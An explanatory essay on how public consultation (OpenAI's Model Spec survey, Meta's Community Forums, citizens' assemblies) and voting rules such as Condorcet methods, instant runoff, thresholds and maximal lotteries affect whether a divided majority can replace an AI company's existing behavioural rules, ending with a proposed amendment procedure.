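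In 2025, OpenAI ran a survey about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible responses to each and giving their reasons. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses, and participants did not review the Model Spec itself.

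OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. That figure of 80% may overstate support for the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from earlier data on human preferences, so it may have favoured popular answers even where the Model Spec was unclear.

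Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly with another AI model's help, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the survey, lists a change to the rules on political content among those OpenAI adopted. OpenAI declined to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular audiences.

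The reviewers worried that permissive rules could enable mass political manipulation, which a participant judging one conversation would have little reason to think about. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether the changes matched what they had meant.

### What happens to the divisive questions?

OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and Polis gives higher scores to statements that every group supports. Both are sensible ways to find agreement, but they can leave a company's existing rule in force on the questions where people most want a say.

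Suppose a chatbot refuses to write one-sided political speeches, and almost nobody likes this. One opinion group wants it to write the speech as requested. The other wants it to write the speech and add a note about the opposing case. Here are the scores that the Polis formula would give:

| Rule | Support in first group | Support in second group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the speech as requested | 90% | 30% | 0.27 |
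| Write the speech and add a note | 30% | 90% | 0.27 |
| Refuse | 5% | 5% | 0.0025 |

With a cut-off of 0.723, neither reform passes. If the company keeps its existing rule unless a new one passes, the chatbot will go on refusing. Refusal has by far the lowest score, but as the default it doesn't have to reach the cut-off. This is a same-direction split, and the high cut-off makes it harder to overcome.

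A broader statement might save the reform. If 95% of each group agreed that the chatbot should write the speech, that statement would score 0.90. Any participant could have proposed it on Polis, whereas participants in OpenAI's survey never saw the criteria that others had written. Even with that score, the company would decide whether to add the note.

The result would be easier to defend if the two groups wanted opposite things, for example if the second group wanted the chatbot to avoid politics altogether. A Polis score can't distinguish this case from the example in the table, because participants vote on each statement separately and don't rank the statements.

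OpenAI's survey data contain real examples of divisive points dropping out. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published two sets of participants' criteria for a good response to each of 986 prompts. The full set includes conflicting criteria, and the "core" set keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt.

In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full set includes a demand for "a clear moral objection" and another for a "neutral, non‑judgmental tone". The core set omits both, but includes demands that the model warn about the legal risks and challenge the stereotype. If OpenAI wrote a rule from the core set alone, it would have no guidance on whether the model should also condemn the plan, and would have to rely on its existing rules.

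Hitzig and colleagues point out that the core set often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they published the full set so that others could study the disagreements. They also found that leaving out the conflicts made little difference to predictions. In a follow-up study, the core set matched the crowd's order of preference in 76% of comparisons between responses, and the full set in 75%. But each comparison was between versions of a response that participants had already ranked highest, so they may seldom have had to choose on the points that the core set leaves out.

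OpenAI accepts that on some questions no single rule will satisfy everyone, and its main answer is to let users choose. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which users and developers can. Letting users choose works well for things like tone, because one person can have a blunt chatbot and another a gentle one, but it works badly for rules that protect other people. If political campaigns could switch off the limits on tailored persuasion, voters who wanted those limits would lose their protection.

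### Meta's forums

Meta's Community Forums give participants more time to discuss the issues. Meta says it chooses the subject and works with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on the briefing materials. Participants discuss the proposals in groups of eight to ten, question experts, and complete the same survey before and after. The first forum on generative AI, in October 2023, had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares these participants with 1,108 people who did not take part in the discussions. A second forum, in 2024, involved 887 people in five other countries.

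According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the 2023 forum helped persuade designers to make AI agents more neutral by default and influenced the company's approach to chatbot memory. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use people's past conversations to give them a better experience, provided users knew about it. Meta had commercial reasons to want this anyway, so the memory policy is weak evidence that the public changed the company's mind.

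An earlier forum on bullying in virtual worlds is a clearer case. Meta says the forum "played a direct role" in the addition of mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public worlds. In both cases, the evidence is Meta's own account.

In November 2025, Meta held a forum on AI agents with five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal. The 503 participants, from India and the United States, were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they were more cautious about medical and financial tasks, but more open to independent agents if users had safeguards such as final approval.

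The newest company exercise, a forum on wearable devices, was also held that month, and its results were published in June 2026. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports what the forum's 319 American participants thought of AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. Support for letting wearers control when the glasses process and capture their surroundings rose from 72.5% before the discussions to 85.5% afterwards. Opposition to glasses that always process their surroundings and automatically select what to capture rose from 54.7% to 72.7%.

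All three proposals about capture concerned the wearer's control, and none gave bystanders a say. In their discussions, participants worried about recording people who had not agreed to it. They could raise this with experts but could not add a proposal that the glasses should ask bystanders first. The report on the discussions includes their concern, but the survey on capture could not measure how many people would have supported such a rule.

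In Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, participants also considered who should decide how people use the glasses in public. After the discussions, 67.9% supported leaving it to the users, 38.9% supported government rules and 23.9% supported letting companies decide. They rated each proposal separately, so these figures don't show how they would rank the three. Indian participants slightly favoured government rules in public places.

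Meta's product teams "receive briefings" on the results. The forum had no rule for settling the difference between the two countries, so Meta can sell the same glasses with the same settings in both, sell different versions, or change nothing. Few American participants wanted companies to decide how people use the glasses in public, but they were asked about rules for users, not about who should design the product.

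### Should public input bind companies?

At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. The public can comment but has no vote. AI companies have several good reasons for this arrangement, though the reasons apply to some rules much better than others.

A company is responsible for what its models do, so if a chatbot helps someone commit a crime, the victims can sue the company but not the people who voted for a permissive rule. OpenAI therefore reserves its hard rules mostly for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaches of the law and attempts to undermine its system of instructions. Few people would want a survey to overturn those rules. But many of the disputed questions concern legal content that adults disagree about, such as political speeches. The company's responsibility for serious harm is a weaker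 reason to overrule the public on these questions.

Expertise is another reason not to adopt the public's answers automatically. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the forums as a complement to advice from experts, academics and others. OpenAI argues that its participants judged responses in isolation, without weighing effects on society such as targeted political persuasion. That is a fair objection, but the problem is partly a result of how OpenAI designed the survey. In a forum like Meta's, participants could learn about the risk of mass persuasion, question experts, and then say whether they still wanted the rule.

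Companies can also protect minorities from rules that a majority would like. In Anthropic's trial, the public's principles led to lower measured bias, which is mildly reassuring. But the participants were all Americans who already knew something about generative AI, and another public might choose different principles. OpenAI's survey was similarly limited to people who could read English. A thousand people are enough to reveal common complaints, but a minority in a country the survey never reached could reasonably refuse to be represented by them, or by a company's managers, whom no user elected.

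Critics object mainly to that lack of accountability. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and officials are making high-stakes choices in private, and that AI governance should be representative, transparent and accountable. Austin is also sceptical of a joint safety body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up. The companies say they modelled it on the American financial industry's self-regulator, but that organisation works because a government agency supervises it. A company's promise to follow public input would be similarly weak if the company could withdraw it whenever the public chose something inconvenient.

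Some critics think a company is the wrong body to hold the consultation. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* says *Claude's Constitution* cannot settle whether armed forces should use AI to identify bombing targets, which it calls "a question for legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics". Better consultation by Anthropic would not answer this objection, because the decision affects far more people than its users. The objection is much weaker against a survey about whether a chatbot should be friendly.

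Independent organisers could at least take the choice of questions away from the companies. The Collective Intelligence Project runs its own international surveys, the Global Dialogues, and its *Democracy and AI* reports that Meta, Cohere and several public bodies have used the findings. Landemore (2026) goes further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposing a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could ask whether companies should build a model at all, which the company exercises did not. But it would need a government or a company to carry out its decisions, and either could refuse unless it had agreed in advance to be bound.

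In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how the county should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations "with strong consensus". Unlike a company's managers, the county's leaders are elected, which gives them a reason to take the recommendations seriously. But when a recommendation falls short of strong consensus, the county's existing practice continues unless officials decide to change it, and the same would be true at a company.

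## Which voting and review rules keep a default from winning through division?

The voting rule affects whether a divided majority can replace the policy in force. The earlier example of 100 voters shows how much. C, the present practice, lets an AI company decide alone when to release a model, L requires a government licence and O requires approval from outside auditors:

- 30 voters: C, then L, then O
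- 36 voters: L, then C, then O
- 34 voters: O, then L, then C

L is the Condorcet winner.

### The same voters under different rules

In *approval voting*, people vote for every option they find acceptable. In an *instant runoff*, they rank the options. If none has a majority of first choices, the organisers eliminate the one with the fewest and count its ballots for each voter's next choice.

The last column below changes only the second choice of O's 34 supporters, from L to C. C is then the Condorcet winner and ought to stay.

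| Rule | Rankings as above | If O's supporters put C second |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no vote, on O | C stays, 66–34 | C stays, 66–34 |
| Separate yes-or-no votes on L and O | L passes with 70 votes | Both fail |
| Approval voting, majority needed, everyone approves only a first choice | C stays | C stays |
| Instant runoff | L wins, 66–34 against O | L wins, 66–34 against O |
| Condorcet rule | L wins | C stays |
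| 75% needed to replace C | C stays, since L gets 70 | C stays |

Separate votes give the right answer in both columns only if people vote honestly. If the audit supporters reject the licence, hoping to get audits later, L receives 36 votes and C survives. British members of Parliament may have held out in this way in March 2019, when they rejected all eight Brexit options.

openDemocracy's *No exit for Brexit?* (2019) tried to extract a winner from those votes by treating yes, abstain and no as three grades. A customs union came first, while the government's deal and leaving without a deal were among the worst. This identifies the option that members rejected least, but not whether a majority preferred it to the default. The grades are also doubtful, because cabinet ministers abstained on instruction.

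The result under approval voting depends on how many voters approve of options besides their first choice. If 15 of the 34 audit supporters also approve of a licence, the licence gets 51 votes and wins.

An instant runoff prevents C from surviving just because its critics are divided, but it can also remove a status quo that deserves to stay. In the last column, it eliminates C first because C has the fewest first choices, although 64 of the 100 voters prefer C to L. In the earlier opposite-direction example, it also eliminates the present rule first, because only 30 of the 100 people rank it first, even though it would beat either rival in a two-way vote.

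A 75% threshold has the opposite fault, because it keeps C in place permanently even though L beats C with 70 votes. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) defends high thresholds because they protect the status quo from accidental majorities and stop policy from going round in circles. In the cyclic version of the example, where C's supporters put O second, repeated majority votes could keep changing the policy for ever. If replacing a policy takes more than two thirds of the vote, L replaces C with 70 votes and then stays, because O gets only 64 against it.

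### New Zealand's two referendums

New Zealand let voters choose which reform would face the status quo. In 1992 the country used first-past-the-post for parliamentary elections, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins. In a referendum that September, voters said whether they wanted to change the system and which of four alternatives they preferred. The result was not binding, but according to *The 1992 referendum*, the government had made a pledge about what would follow a vote for change.

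The New Zealand Electoral Commission's *A Royal Commission and two referendums* reports that 84.7% voted for change. On the second question, 70.5% chose mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), under which a party's share of seats roughly matches its share of the vote. The single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats, came second with 17.4%. MMP beat first-past-the-post by 53.9% to 46.1% in a binding vote in 1993, according to Te Ara's *Results of the 1993 constitutional referendum*.

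The final vote was necessary because the 84.7% support for change in general greatly overstated support for MMP, which won 53.9%. Some people may have wanted change but not MMP, and others may have changed their minds during the campaign. Turnout in 1992 was only 55%, so the two votes may also have attracted different people.

The procedure stopped the government from choosing the weakest reform to run against the status quo. In Australia in 1999, the same procedure would probably have sent the proposal for a directly elected president to the final vote, because that was the first choice of just over half of voters.

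The C, L, O example shows two remaining weaknesses in New Zealand's method. If voters answer honestly, L wins the choice between reforms by 66 to 34 and then beats C by 70 to 30. But if 17 of C's 30 supporters vote for O as the preferred reform, O wins that contest by 51 to 49 and then loses the final vote to C by 66 to 34. The 17 take little risk, because they can still vote for C in the final vote. Audit supporters who anticipate this can prevent it by backing L themselves.

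Letting only people who want change choose the reform would make the trick easier. L would lead O by 36 to 34, so three supporters of C who pretended to want change could put O in the final.

The other weakness is that the process opens by asking whether to change at all. Licence supporters prefer C to audits, so if they expect audits (O) to win the choice between reforms, they have reason to vote against any change. C would then get 66 votes, and the process would end before anyone compared C with L. It would be safer to choose the reform first and ask about change only once, in the final vote.

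Neither weakness decided the outcome in New Zealand. The official totals in the New Zealand Gazette's *Electoral Referendum Results and Law Practitioners Notice* show that 186,027 people voted to keep first-past-the-post. MMP led the next most popular reform by almost 600,000 votes, so supporters of the old system were too few to choose a weaker opponent for it.

A review can confirm a policy as well as remove it. New Zealand used a similar ballot in 2011 to review MMP, by then the status quo, and 57.8% voted to keep it, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Referendum Results* (2011). Among the alternatives, first-past-the-post did best, with 46.7% (Te Ara's *Results of the 1992 and 2011 indicative referendums*).

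### British Columbia's agreed proposal

The Canadian province of British Columbia settled the division among reformers before the public voted. In 2004, a citizens' assembly of ordinary residents studied electoral systems, held 50 public hearings and received more than 1,600 written submissions. Its members chose the single transferable vote over a mixed system by 123 votes to 31, then voted 146 to 7 to recommend their own version, BC-STV, to the province.

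In the May 2005 referendum, voters chose whether to adopt BC-STV "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform". About 57.7% voted yes. FairVote's *BC-STV* explains that the proposal needed 60% of all votes and a majority in 60% of the electoral districts, so the old system stayed.

The assembly had taken the choice of reform away from politicians and given reformers a single proposal to agree on, but the threshold remained and blocked it. New Zealand's reform would have failed under the same threshold.

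It is less clear whether the threshold did harm. Only about 39% supported BC-STV in a second referendum in 2009, so the threshold may have protected the province from a temporary majority. But people might have grown used to the new system if they had tried it. The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Final report* had allowed for mistakes by asking for a review after three elections, with citizens taking part. Such a review offers some of the protection of a high threshold without blocking the first change.

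### Putting the status quo on the ballot

Most voting theory treats all options alike. Shapiro and Talmon (2017), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that the status quo needs a special place, because every proposal would move away from it. They object first to ballots that leave it out. If officials ask residents which of three sites a hospital should move to, they in effect veto the status quo, because residents who want the hospital to stay where it is cannot say so.

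Even when the status quo is on the ballot, a proposal can win although most voters prefer the status quo to it. Shapiro and Talmon borrow an example with nine voters and four options: the status quo and proposals a, b and c. Four voters put c first, three put a first and two put b first, and all nine put the status quo second. If the option with the most first choices wins, c is adopted, although five of the nine voters prefer the status quo to c.

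Their remedy first removes every proposal that fails to beat the status quo in a one-to-one vote. In the original C, L, O example, this removes O and leaves L, which wins. If O's supporters rank C second, the rule removes both reforms and C stays. In the cyclic version, only L beats C, so L wins. Most voters in that version prefer O to L, but the rule has already removed O because most voters prefer C to O.

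A harder case arises when several proposals all beat the status quo and form a cycle among themselves. Suppose 100 voters rank three reforms, X, Y and Z, above the present rule:

- 35 voters: X, Y, Z, present rule
- 33 voters: Y, Z, X, present rule
- 32 voters: Z, X, Y, present rule

A group of 100 people can all rank the current policy last and still be divided over the alternatives, with X beating Y, Y beating Z, and Z beating X, each by roughly two to one. Shapiro and Talmon's most conservative rule keeps the status quo whenever such a cycle occurs, so the current policy would win entirely because its critics are divided. They acknowledge that the rule can go against a unanimous preference.

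Shapiro and Talmon also offer a rule that chooses the reform with the largest majority over the status quo. They think voters can judge such comparisons more reliably because they already know the status quo. In this example, all three reforms tie at 100 to 0, so the rule allows any of them. Voters rank the reforms differently and so care which one is chosen, but every voter gets something better than the status quo.

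Organisers can do the count without a computer. They put the surviving proposals to a show of hands two at a time, keep the winner of each vote, and then test the last winner against any proposal it has not yet faced. The philosopher Ramon Llull described the first part of this method in 1299.

A vote can only select a proposal that someone has put on the ballot. For complicated texts such as laws, Shapiro and Talmon suggest starting from the current text, voting on edits, and then repeating this with the revised version. This would suit a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, where people may object to a sentence without wanting to rewrite the rest.

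### Changing the voting rule itself

A threshold gives little protection if a smaller majority can lower it. Talmon and Shapiro (2021) give the example of a group that needs two thirds to pass a proposal but only a simple majority to amend its rules. Three fifths of the members can lower the threshold to three fifths and then pass any proposal they support.

*In the Beginning there were n Agents* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2020) starts with a group that has no rules. It assumes that every vote should count equally, that extra support should never defeat a proposal, and that the group should never accept two proposals when nobody could support both. Under these assumptions, a proposal needs more than half the votes. If the group also begins with the least demanding rule that fits them, it begins with a simple majority.

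A later change to the threshold must win enough votes to meet the old threshold or the new one, whichever is higher. Suppose 30 of 100 members want a simple majority, 30 want a 60% threshold and 40 want 75%. Starting from a simple majority, the group can move to 60%, because 70 members want a threshold at least that high, but not to 75%, because only 40 want that.

If the threshold is already 75%, however, the 60 members who want to lower it cannot, because they need more than 75 votes. Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2021), in *How to Amend a Constitution?*, warn that a rule so hard to change may lose its legitimacy or provoke a revolt. They propose choosing the highest threshold with enough supporters to meet it, regardless of the current one. Here that would be 60%.

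*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) gives another reason to protect the amendment rule. Earlier work found that simple majority is the only stable rule among those that count every vote equally. Gafni also considers rules that give some people more power, and finds that only dictatorship is sure to last if each person is equally likely to vote either way on any future question and people who don't care which rule applies may vote for a change.

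For example, suppose three voters decide by majority rule, and each gets her way three times out of four on average. Two of them propose a rule that lets either one pass a motion alone. The change doesn't hurt those two, who still get their way three times out of four, but the third voter's chance falls to one half. Then one of the two uses the new rule to make herself dictator.

In this scenario, voters are short-sighted, and the first step works only if indifferent voters choose change. If they keep the existing rule instead, majority rule survives. A small bias towards the status quo is therefore useful when people vote on the voting rule itself. Gafni doubts that a separate, stricter rule for amendments is always enough, because people who control budgets and appointments through ordinary votes may be able to make it meaningless.

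### What open proposals, reviews and expiry dates cost

Opening the agenda can raise changes that officials would never consider. Carpenter (2023), in *Agenda Democracy*, gives the example of people in Britain and the United States who petitioned legislatures against slavery, a question that many members had assumed they could not or should not take up. Carpenter also wants researchers to study illiberal campaigns, which can use the same methods.

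Letting anyone propose or contest a rule can create a backlog. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) simulated a process in which any of 1,000 citizens could propose a rule for a national AI model or contest an existing one. A committee of 25 model developers and 25 randomly chosen citizens made the decisions. Even when everyone acted in good faith, an average of 465 items were waiting after 100 rounds, and only 77% of harmless proposals had entered the constitution.

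This result follows partly from the set-up. Citizens made 20 new proposals a round and the committee could handle 20 items, so every claim that a rule was contested added to the queue. A larger committee staff or a signature requirement might solve the problem. The backlog was worse when bad actors deliberately filed false claims of disagreement. Averaged over all those simulations, the queue reached 2,737 items and only 40% of harmless proposals got through.

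The process usually kept harmful rules out until more than 55% of citizens were trying to add them. Giving developers three quarters of the committee's seats kept those rules out however many citizens tried to add them, but only because the simulation assumed that no developer would act badly. Someone who distrusts AI companies would reject that assumption. Beltoft and colleagues accept that such a committee would leave citizens with less power.

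Another proposal is to mark some rules as *contested* and print the minority's version beside the main one. The committee would review these rules on a schedule and could then adopt the minority version as the main one. This keeps a losing proposal available for the next review and makes it visible when one group always loses. But the main version may still govern the model between reviews, so recording a disagreement does not by itself remove the default.

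An *expiry date* puts more pressure on people to agree than a review does, because the rule ends if they fail. It can also win over people who fear being stuck with a permanent rule, but it gives more power to whoever sets the agenda. Suppose C expires in December and, without a new rule, the company can't release anything, which all 100 voters rank last. If the agenda setter offers only O, O passes unanimously, even though 66 voters prefer L to O and 66 prefer C to O. An expiry date is much safer when voters can choose among all the options.

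A *neutral interim default* is a temporary rule that applies during a dispute and favours neither side. During an argument over releases, for example, a company might offer a model only to approved partners. Neutral rules are hard to find, and a small company that was not approved would not consider this one neutral. The side that minds the interim rule least can also wait longer, so it will get better terms from those in a hurry. If everyone finds the rule tolerable, they have little reason to settle the dispute.

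Each of these methods also makes the rules less predictable. A business that builds a product on a chatbot needs to know how the chatbot will behave next year, and the developer must retrain and test the model after a rule changes. Frequent reviews would suit a rule about tone better than one that other safety measures depend on.

### Voting rules inside AI training

Training methods already contain implicit voting rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explains that standard RLHF acts like the *Borda count*, which gives an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it.

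The Borda count sometimes misses the Condorcet winner. For example, two of five people might rank three colours red, green, blue, while the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the first choice of a majority, but red wins the count with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green. A model that followed the count would favour red. In the C, L, O example, the count does elect the Condorcet winner, L, with 136 points against 96 for C and 68 for O.

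*Jackpot!* recommends a *maximal lottery*, which picks an option at random, with the probabilities set so that no rival option beats the pick on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it. In the cyclic version of the C, L, O example, it would choose C 28% of the time, L 32% and O 40%. Few people would accept a random choice of who approves a dangerous model, though random variation may be harmless in a chatbot's wording.

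*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares how badly standard RLHF and a method based on maximal lotteries can serve people on average in the worst case. When people's choices closely follow the strength of their preferences, the worst-case loss under standard RLHF is about twice as large. The difference may be much smaller on ordinary data.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found that five voting rules all put a set of AI models in the same order. The models were versions of one small model, some trained on the preferences of panels that matched the American population. An AI judge ranked their answers against the public constitution from Anthropic's 2023 exercise, and each voting rule combined those rankings. A version trained on a representative panel came first every time. Who takes part may therefore matter more than how organisers count the votes,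 at least when one option is clearly ahead.

A written constitution doesn't remove the need for a voting rule either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that someone must decide whose principles go in and how to settle conflicts between them. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats the principles as voters, with each one's vote going to whichever of two responses fits it better. On this view, a principle could win a public vote and then be outvoted by the other principles during training. An amendment procedure therefore needs to check how the model behaves after a change, as well as what the new text requires.

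In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that Condorcet rules, including the one inside the Habermas machine, let a slight majority override everyone else. They prefer the *proportional veto core*, which gives minorities more protection. Under this rule, a group with 30% of voters can block an option if its members all prefer more than 70% of the available options to that option.

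In the C, L, O example, audit supporters can block C because they are 34% of the voters and prefer two of the three options to it. The other 66% can block O, and no group can block L. In the opposite-direction example, each group of critics can block the other's proposal, but neither can block the present rule. The veto core therefore gives the same answers as a Condorcet rule in both examples.

Its weakness is that the result depends on how many options there are. If someone adds nine copies of O to the ballot, audit supporters prefer ten of the twelve options to L, which is enough to block L. The other voters can no longer block O, so O wins. Chooi and colleagues weight the options differently to handle very large sets of possible texts, and say the weights must be broadly acceptable. Whoever chose the weights would have much of an agenda setter's power.

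Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a society should permit, such as which AI outputs are acceptable. They would exclude an option if too few people approve of it, if it burdens a minority disproportionately, or if a clearly better one exists. In their version of the veto core, people cannot join in blocking an option they approve of. Several options or none may pass these tests, so someone must still choose among those that pass or decide what to do if none does.

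### A procedure for amending an AI system's rules

An AI company, or a public body that runs its own model, could combine the more promising of these rules as follows:

1. Anyone may propose a change to a behavioural rule. A proposal goes forward once a fixed number of people sign it.
2. An independent, randomly chosen panel merges duplicates and publishes its reasons for rejecting anything. The company must say before the vote which proposals it would refuse on legal or safety grounds.
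3. A representative sample of users and other affected people hears the arguments, then ranks all the proposals and the present rule on one ballot.
4. The organisers remove every proposal that does not beat the present rule by a majority. If none is left, the present rule stays.
5. If one remaining proposal beats all the others, it wins. If none does, the one with the largest majority over the present rule wins, and a random draw settles ties.
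6. The company tests the retrained model against the new rule. After two years, participants vote again with the earlier rule on the ballot, and the new rule stays unless something beats it.
7. A short, published list of rules against catastrophic harm needs two thirds to change in either direction. Lowering that threshold also takes two thirds.

Under steps 4 and 5, the present rule stays only if no proposal on the ballot can beat it. So if the present rule is the Condorcet winner, it always stays.

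In the original C, L, O example, which tests a same-direction split, O loses to C and drops out, while L beats C by 70 to 30 and wins. C's supporters cannot save it with the tactic that worked in the two-stage ballot, because the other 70 people rank L above C regardless. If C's supporters ranked O first to hurt L, O, their last choice, would win. If the audit supporters really prefer C to a licence, both proposals drop out and C stays, as it should.

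In the opposite-direction example, the stricter and looser proposals each lose to the present rule, so the procedure keeps it.

The chatbot that refuses to write one-sided political speeches is a more realistic test. If most people in each group prefer the other group's reform to a refusal, both reforms beat the current rule and the more popular one wins, whereas neither passed under Polis's scoring.

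A blocked agreement is harder for any voting procedure to fix. Seventy votes will not be enough if L needs 75% or if the company can refuse the result. Step 7 deliberately allows some blocking because a mistake about catastrophic harm may be impossible to reverse. For other rules, the procedure works only if the company has bound itself in advance, through a contract or a law that outsiders can enforce. Without that, a vote of 70 to 30 would at least show that C stayed in force because the company refused the result, not because its critics disagreed.

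The procedure also has drawbacks when it works. A bare majority can impose a rule that a minority strongly dislikes, and the panel in step 2 has some power over the agenda. When proposals combine several issues, some package will nearly always beat the current rule, so determined campaigners could change it at every vote. Voting on one rule at a time and waiting two years between votes would slow this down. Requiring a two-thirds majority for everything would slow it further, but then a licence that 60 of 100 voters supported would lose to a practice that only 40 wanted to keep.
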